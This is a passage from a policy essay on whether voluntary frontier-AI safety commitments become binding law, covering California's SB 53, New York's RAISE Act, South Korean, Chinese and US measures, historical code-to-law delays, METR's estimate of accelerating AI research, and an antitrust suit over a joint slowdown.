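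Under SB 53, each company still chooses its own thresholds. One developer might add safeguards when its model makes a novice slightly more likely to produce a dangerous virus, while another waits until the model can guide the novice through every step. Both can comply with the law, although the second allows far more risk. The first would break the law if it released a model that crossed its own threshold without the promised safeguards, even if the second could legally release the same model. A cautious company therefore takes on more legal risk by making a precise promise, which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer vague ones.

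An early dispute concerned that kind of wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework seemed to require for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI answered that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and called the wording ambiguous. Only the state's attorney general can sue under these provisions, so the group could not take its complaint to court. Still, SB 53 added a possible penalty to what would previously have been a risk to OpenAI's reputation.

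A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. It can keep its most ambitious promises in a separate document. Anthropic published a compliance framework for California in December 2025 and kept its older voluntary policy alongside it. The law did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its commitment to pause development two months later.

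SB 53 limits this freedom in one useful way, by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. Its maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is trivial for these companies compared with Europe's 3% of turnover, so the law depends more on publicity, whistleblowers and the fear of being exposed in court than on fines.

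The voluntary policies shaped SB 53 more directly than they shaped any other AI law, because SB 53 largely makes it compulsory to have one. Wiener had proposed binding rules in February 2024, before the Seoul summit, so the policies didn't cause the law. His earlier bill also shows that legislators were willing to go further, and the company policies may even have made the milder version easier to accept. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it would stop competitors from abandoning practices that Anthropic already followed. DNA suppliers give the same reason for wanting a law on screening.

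### New York's narrower version

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like the bill Newsom vetoed, it would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with wording close to California's. The changes removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million. Large developers must still publish a framework, follow it and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The agreement also created an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee these developers.

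Technology companies had lobbied hard against the stricter version, and the final one is closer to what they wanted. Hochul publicly justified the changes by saying that matching California would create a common standard, which does benefit companies and possibly regulators. That reason explains the similar wording better than it explains the lower fines, since companies can follow one set of rules even if the penalties differ. New York's immediate model was California's statute, so the voluntary policies influenced RAISE mainly indirectly.

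### South Korea

In May 2024, South Korea hosted the summit at which AI companies, including its own Naver and Samsung, made the Seoul commitments. Seven months later, its National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. Under the act, developers of the most powerful models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system to manage those risks, and report the results to the science ministry.

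The Act's safety duty resembles the Seoul commitments, which preceded it, but the law as a whole did not result from them. A parliamentary subcommittee had approved an earlier version of the Act in February 2023, more than a year before the summit. The Act also covers much else, including support for the AI industry, labels on AI-generated content, and systems used in sensitive fields such as health care and hiring. The summit may still have helped the safety duty survive the negotiations.

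The safety duty is also narrow in practice. The implementing rules apply it only to models that were trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations and meet further conditions. When the law took effect, officials said they knew of no model that qualified. A company can be fined for neglecting the duty only if it disobeys a corrective order, and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The maximum fine is about $20,000. South Korea has gone further than California by writing a general duty to reduce risk into law, but large developers face weaker penalties for breaking it.

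### From technical guidance to standards in China

China issued a binding rule first and filled in the details later. The Interim Measures of August 2023 require companies that offer public AI services capable of influencing opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment. They list broad aims, such as upholding "core socialist values" and avoiding discrimination, but an engineer could not work out from these what to test.

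A technical committee, TC260, supplied the tests. Its guidance of February 2024 told companies to prepare at least 2,000 test questions and required acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample. In April 2025 the government issued a national standard on the same subject, covering 31 kinds of risk. The standard is officially only recommended, but Zhang and colleagues explain that it gives concrete criteria for the compulsory assessment, so a company that ignores it would have to persuade officials in some other way that its model is safe. The EU code has a similar effect.

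China already required labels on some synthetic content when TC260 published a voluntary labelling guide in August 2023. Labelling went a step further than the previous example when a compulsory national standard took effect two years later. In both cases, the guidance shaped how companies comply with the law but did not create the legal requirement.

These standards mostly cover content, and the rules on catastrophic risk remain much less binding. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, discusses weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control but is not binding. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a more detailed voluntary framework in July 2025. Under it, crossing a "yellow line" calls for stronger protection, and crossing a "red line", such as making harmful biological agents easier to obtain, can halt a model's development or release.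 It resembles a Western frontier safety policy, and Zhang and colleagues recommend that China make such policies compulsory.

China could make the red lines in its voluntary AI framework binding fairly quickly. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, already mentions monitoring and assessing AI risks. In November 2026, the country's economic planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems (ifeng, *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*). If those standards include the red lines, the voluntary framework will have served as a draft for law. Judging by the existing standards, officials may find it easier to write limits on forbidden content, which they have regulated for decades, than limits on what a model can do.

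### Washington's accord and three bills

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for all AI, according to *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. The commitments are voluntary, like those of 2023, but the government has since set deadlines for them. By 31 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

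Outside auditors would address a serious gap in the earlier promises, since METR could review Anthropic only by invitation. But the companies have to hire them before the minimum standards are due, so the first auditors may start work without knowing what to check. The accord did at least attract Meta, which refused to sign the European code. It is easier to sign because it imposes no binding duty.

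Members of Congress have put forward three stronger proposals, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
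| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for unintended harm to third parties, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Even the weakest of these would give the government a power it lacks under SB 53, which lets a company release a model that officials consider dangerous if the company follows its own framework. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

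None of the three would override stronger state laws. Federal pre-emption has been the main threat to SB 53 and RAISE. The Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ban on state AI regulation. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Zhang and colleagues point out that an order generally cannot override these laws without an act of Congress, and both SB 53 and RAISE are still law.

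Any bill that has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. That improves the prospects for a new bill, though Trump could veto it. The accord might make a new bill less likely, because Malhotra and his co-authors found that voluntary action reduced the demand for regulation most when a whole industry took part, and the accord covers most of the leading American developers. But if the auditors find serious problems and publish them, the accord could give Congress a reason to act and standards to copy.

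## Whether the older cases are a guide to advanced AI

California's law on frontier AI took effect about 29 months after the first companies made their commitments to the White House. That looks faster than most of the older cases, but the ranking depends heavily on which dates are used. The table gives the most obvious dates for six codes, then others that are just as defensible.

| Code | Obvious dates | Delay | Other defensible dates | Delay |
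|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident guidelines | Notification guidelines, January 1985, to convention in force, October 1986 | 21 months | Model assistance agreements, 1967, to assistance convention in force, 1987 | About 20 years |
| Radioactive sources code | Revised code, September 2003, to US statute, August 2005 | 23 months | First version, September 2000, to the same statute | Nearly 5 years |
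| AI companies' commitments | White House, July 2023, to California's law in force, January 2026 | About 29 months | Seoul promise to stop development, May 2024, to a law requiring it | No such law yet |
| UK device code | Code, October 2018, to first duties in force, April 2024 | 5½ years | Code to a law containing all 13 guidelines | Not yet, after 8 years |
| Nuclear protection recommendations | First booklet, 1972, to convention in force, 1987 | About 15 years | First booklet to a treaty on domestic protection in force, 2016 | 44 years |
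| Electricity grid standards | Industry council, 1968, to enforceable standards, 2007 | 39 years | Industry's agreed bill, February 1999, to Energy Policy Act, August 2005 | 6½ years |

With the other start dates, the grid standards move from last place to second and the accident guidelines drop from first to third. The start date determines whether the count measures how long a practice stayed voluntary (from the earliest text) or how quickly lawmakers took up a finished text (from the final draft). The end date matters too, because the first law often contains only the easiest part of a code. California enforces the policies that companies write for themselves, so its 29 months is weak evidence of how long a stricter duty would take.

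All six codes became binding at least in part, so judging by them overstates how quickly codes in general become binding. The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA were issued in June 1976 and, fifty years later, still bind only institutions that take federal money.

Governments spent most of each delay waiting rather than drafting. They adopted the accident treaties five months after Chernobyl, and TSA issued its first pipeline directive 20 days after Colonial Pipeline discovered the attack. The older delays therefore mostly reflect how long governments did not want a rule. For AI, the important question is how much could change during a similar wait.

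### How much AI changes in 29 months

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence on this question. It relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main result, that the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR "confidently" ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. METR guesses that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

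At twice the earlier pace, 29 months would contain nearly five years of progress at the old rate, and the five and a half years Britain took with connected devices would contain eleven. The estimate falls to 1.4 times the earlier pace when METR includes other developers' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), and 29 months would then contain about three years and five months of progress. METR thinks that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

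The pace may also keep rising, as METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling in the pace of AI progress implies about Anthropic's researchers. AI improves through more computing power and better methods. If each supplied half of the earlier growth and only the methods have sped up, methods must now improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model that gives labour and experiments equal weight, tripling research output without running more experiments takes nine times the labour.

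Cotra's estimate is roughly 4 to 9 times at the start of the acceleration. She puts it at about 10 now, because researchers use up the easiest improvements first. That is close to the 12-fold speed-up Anthropic's staff guessed. If better models then speed up the researchers further, a simple extrapolation, which Cotra calls naive, leads to superintelligence within a year. She had not seen the passages that Anthropic redacted.

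The futurist Ramez Naam disagrees about where this leads. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026), he estimated that AI's contribution to its own improvement would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Each advance makes the next one harder to find, so AI must speed up research enough to offset this. Otherwise, progress will continue to depend on companies adding people and chips.

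One of Naam's reasons was that he saw no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's report, published over five weeks later, weakens that reason but not his argument about diminishing returns, since a single doubling is compatible with both views. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had also expected less, forecasting a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

Another objection is that benchmarks measure the wrong work. Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that they favour tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, which are also the tasks developers train models on. He describes an experiment in which AI agents tackled the research questions of unpublished conference papers without seeing the papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents could build the software but did not abandon approaches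 that had plainly failed. METR also limits its estimate to well-specified tasks. These limits should reassure regulators only somewhat, because some dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a computer, are well specified too.

The dispute over runaway improvement matters less than it might seem for a comparison with the older codes. Even Naam expects AI to progress far faster than nearly any other technology. At that pace, a rule that took as long as Britain's device law would arrive several generations of models late, and if Cotra's extrapolation is right, governments may not get a second attempt at writing one.

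### Few developers

Frontier AI developers are easy to find. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks regulators could concentrate on 5 to 10 companies. By contrast, the planned American rule on reporting cyber incidents would cover 316,000 organisations. Belfield also finds that the AI supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

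The small number of companies developing advanced AI favours binding rules, because a small inspectorate could supervise them. Governments that control the supply of chips also have the same kind of leverage that uranium exporters had. Belfield proposes that these governments allow large purchases of chips only by developers that accept oversight.

It also makes displacement easier, because all the companies in an industry of ten can join one voluntary programme. Belfield acknowledges another weakness in his plan, which is that it assumes progress will keep depending mainly on computing power. METR's finding suggests that better methods now matter more than they did. If so, a developer could reach a dangerous capability with less computing power, perhaps less than the 10<sup>26</sup> operations at which California's law begins to apply.

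### Unsettled measurement

The nuclear codes set their thresholds in kilograms and terabecquerels, so two competent inspectors should agree on whether a source exceeds a threshold. AI has no equivalent unit. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

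Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration shows how hard it can be to tell whether a threshold has been met. According to Cotra, a model reaches it when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, so a company could have defended saying that the threshold had been met or that it had not.

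Poor measurement is a good reason to keep today's numbers out of statutes, where they may stay for decades. It is an equally good reason not to let companies judge themselves, since they can pick whichever estimate suits them. It matters much less for some other duties, because a company can notify the government before a large training run, or give evaluators access, even if people disagree about how to measure danger.

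### Harm that may be hard to see or reverse

Disasters have helped produce many binding rules, but a government can respond only to harm it notices. Some AI incidents are visible, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Other harms may be much harder to trace, such as an AI model's part in designing a pathogen. Outsiders could also have missed the acceleration at Anthropic. Mowshowitz observes that the public models alone could suggest one jump followed by a return to the old pace, and that only the unreleased models rule this out.

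Some of the damage could also be permanent, because nobody can recall stolen model weights or a released virus. This strengthens the case for binding rules that follows from Guzman and Meyer's reasoning about penalties. The older record is also less reassuring than it looks, because governments in those cases could wait for an accident, learn from it and then legislate.

Recombinant DNA is the main counterexample. Scientists feared an irreversible escape of engineered organisms, but Congress dropped its bills to regulate the research, and nobody has shown that such an escape happened. Legislators who treated every conceivable catastrophe as likely would pass some bad laws. They could repeal those laws later, but probably not quickly, because officials and companies that had adapted to them might resist.

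### Competition between companies and between states

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to the Associated Press story *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). This pressure is much stronger than any that makers of cameras and routers faced over publishing a contact page. It weakens voluntary codes where keeping a promise would put a developer behind its competitors, which is a reason to prefer a rule that applies to every developer.

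Competition between states works against such a rule. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He argues that giving up oversight gains a country very little because its lead does not last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.

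That figure supports Abiri's claim that leads are short, but his opponents can use it too, since a country that is barely ahead can't slow down much without losing its lead. Rules shared between the leading states, like those nuclear exporters agreed on, would answer both sides. Without such an agreement on AI, national laws may come fairly quickly but stay weak.

### Codes that the regulated companies wrote

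International agencies wrote the nuclear codes and the British government wrote the code for connected devices, but AI companies wrote their own safety policies. The closest older case is the electricity grid, where industry also wrote the standards. However, FERC can order changes to those standards, and California's officials have no such power over the AI companies' policies.

Rules written by companies are not always weak. Developers know their models best, and at least one has asked for more restraint than Washington wanted. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the industry to slow down. Chan and Huamani report that he and OpenAI's Sam Altman both supported placing independent evaluators inside the leading companies. But a company's policy is most likely to fail because of what it leaves out, and a reviewer who only checks compliance will not find the omissions.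 The difference in authorship is therefore a reason not to enact company policies as they stand, but a weaker argument against codes in general, since independent experts wrote the European one.

### Three policies at their best

The best argument for keeping precautions voluntary at first is that nobody yet knows which ones work. Under Karnofsky's "if-then commitments", a company can try a threshold, discover that it measures the wrong thing and replace it within months. The treaty on nuclear material, by contrast, has changed once since 1979. A law passed in 2024 might have made computing power the legal measure of danger just as it was becoming less reliable. If Naam is right, there is also time to learn from several attempts.

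The weakness of this approach is that companies learn only from the commitments they keep. Anthropic, for example, deleted its commitment to pause before anyone could find out how a pause would work.

Supporters of binding rules now reply that the danger may arrive before the learning is finished. Even Chernobyl did not make reactor safety standards binding. A legislature that waits for an AI disaster might also fail to pass binding rules, and it would have much less time to try again. Abiri adds that clear rules can help companies, because uncertainty about liability also holds them back. Suppliers of synthetic DNA made a similar complaint.

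Early laws need not settle the technical questions. Britain's 1978 rules on genetic manipulation required only notification. Belfield suggests a similar progression for AI, in which companies would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment, and perhaps eventually need approval. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts that automating research tasks will cause an explosion in capabilities. But he thinks a closed loop, in which AI improves itself without people involved, is arguably a more important and practical target for regulation than computing power. A rule aimed at that loop could therefore win support from people who disagree about whether an explosion is likely.

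A binding rule can still be weak, and passing it may use up the political will for a stronger one, as may have happened with Britain's law on connected devices.

A compromise would be to draft the detailed code now and pass a short law that makes it binding when a specified event occurs. The law would name the code, the event and whoever decides whether the event has happened. The event could be a date, a serious incident or a measurement, such as an outside evaluator's finding that AI has doubled the pace of research. Until then, companies would follow the code voluntarily and could report which parts did not work. Sceptics would give up little, since they do not expect the event to happen, and everyone else would avoid negotiating during a crisis.

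Some existing laws contain parts of this design. The EU's AI Act let the Commission impose common rules if no satisfactory code was ready by a set date. But the TSA's long inaction on pipelines shows that a trigger adds very little to a voluntary code if officials can choose not to act on it.

If the trigger were based on measurement, the statute would have to define what counts as AI-driven self-improvement, a question Lorica thinks METR's assessment brings into focus. The company also holds the evidence and may keep it private, as Anthropic did with much of what METR saw. Legislators could reverse the burden of proof, as British law does for approved safety codes. The duties would then apply unless the company showed that it had not reached the threshold, so withholding data would count against it. A fixed date would be cruder but harder to dispute, although companies could lobby in the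 intervening years to postpone it.

### When competitors promise together

A company that will not pause development alone might do so if its rivals paused too. In the United States, a joint promise to pause could be illegal. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and an agreement to improve products more slowly closely resembles an agreement to give customers less for their money.

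On 18 September 2026 four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. Huamani reports that they claim the companies agreed to slow down, mostly on 12 September. That day Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate, and Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less.

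A public essay and some friendly replies are fairly weak evidence of an agreement, especially if nobody committed to a particular pace. If a court did find an agreement, good intentions might not be a sufficient defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and used his essay to ask the government to mediate talks between the companies or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to start work. The two men may have had different activities in mind, since warning a rival about a dangerous flaw carries much less legal risk than agreeing on how fast to develop models. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri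 Republican, had already said at a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would grant such powerful companies an exemption.

The lawsuit can affect voluntary codes before any judge rules on it. Corporate lawyers will probably accept a joint list of safety tests but advise against a joint pause, the promise companies are least able to keep alone. Antitrust law caused a milder version of this problem for Responsible Care.

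The plaintiffs do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down, or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that leaving safety to private agreements between powerful companies would itself be dangerous. A statute would avoid the legal problem, because a company that obeys a statute has not made an agreement with its rivals.
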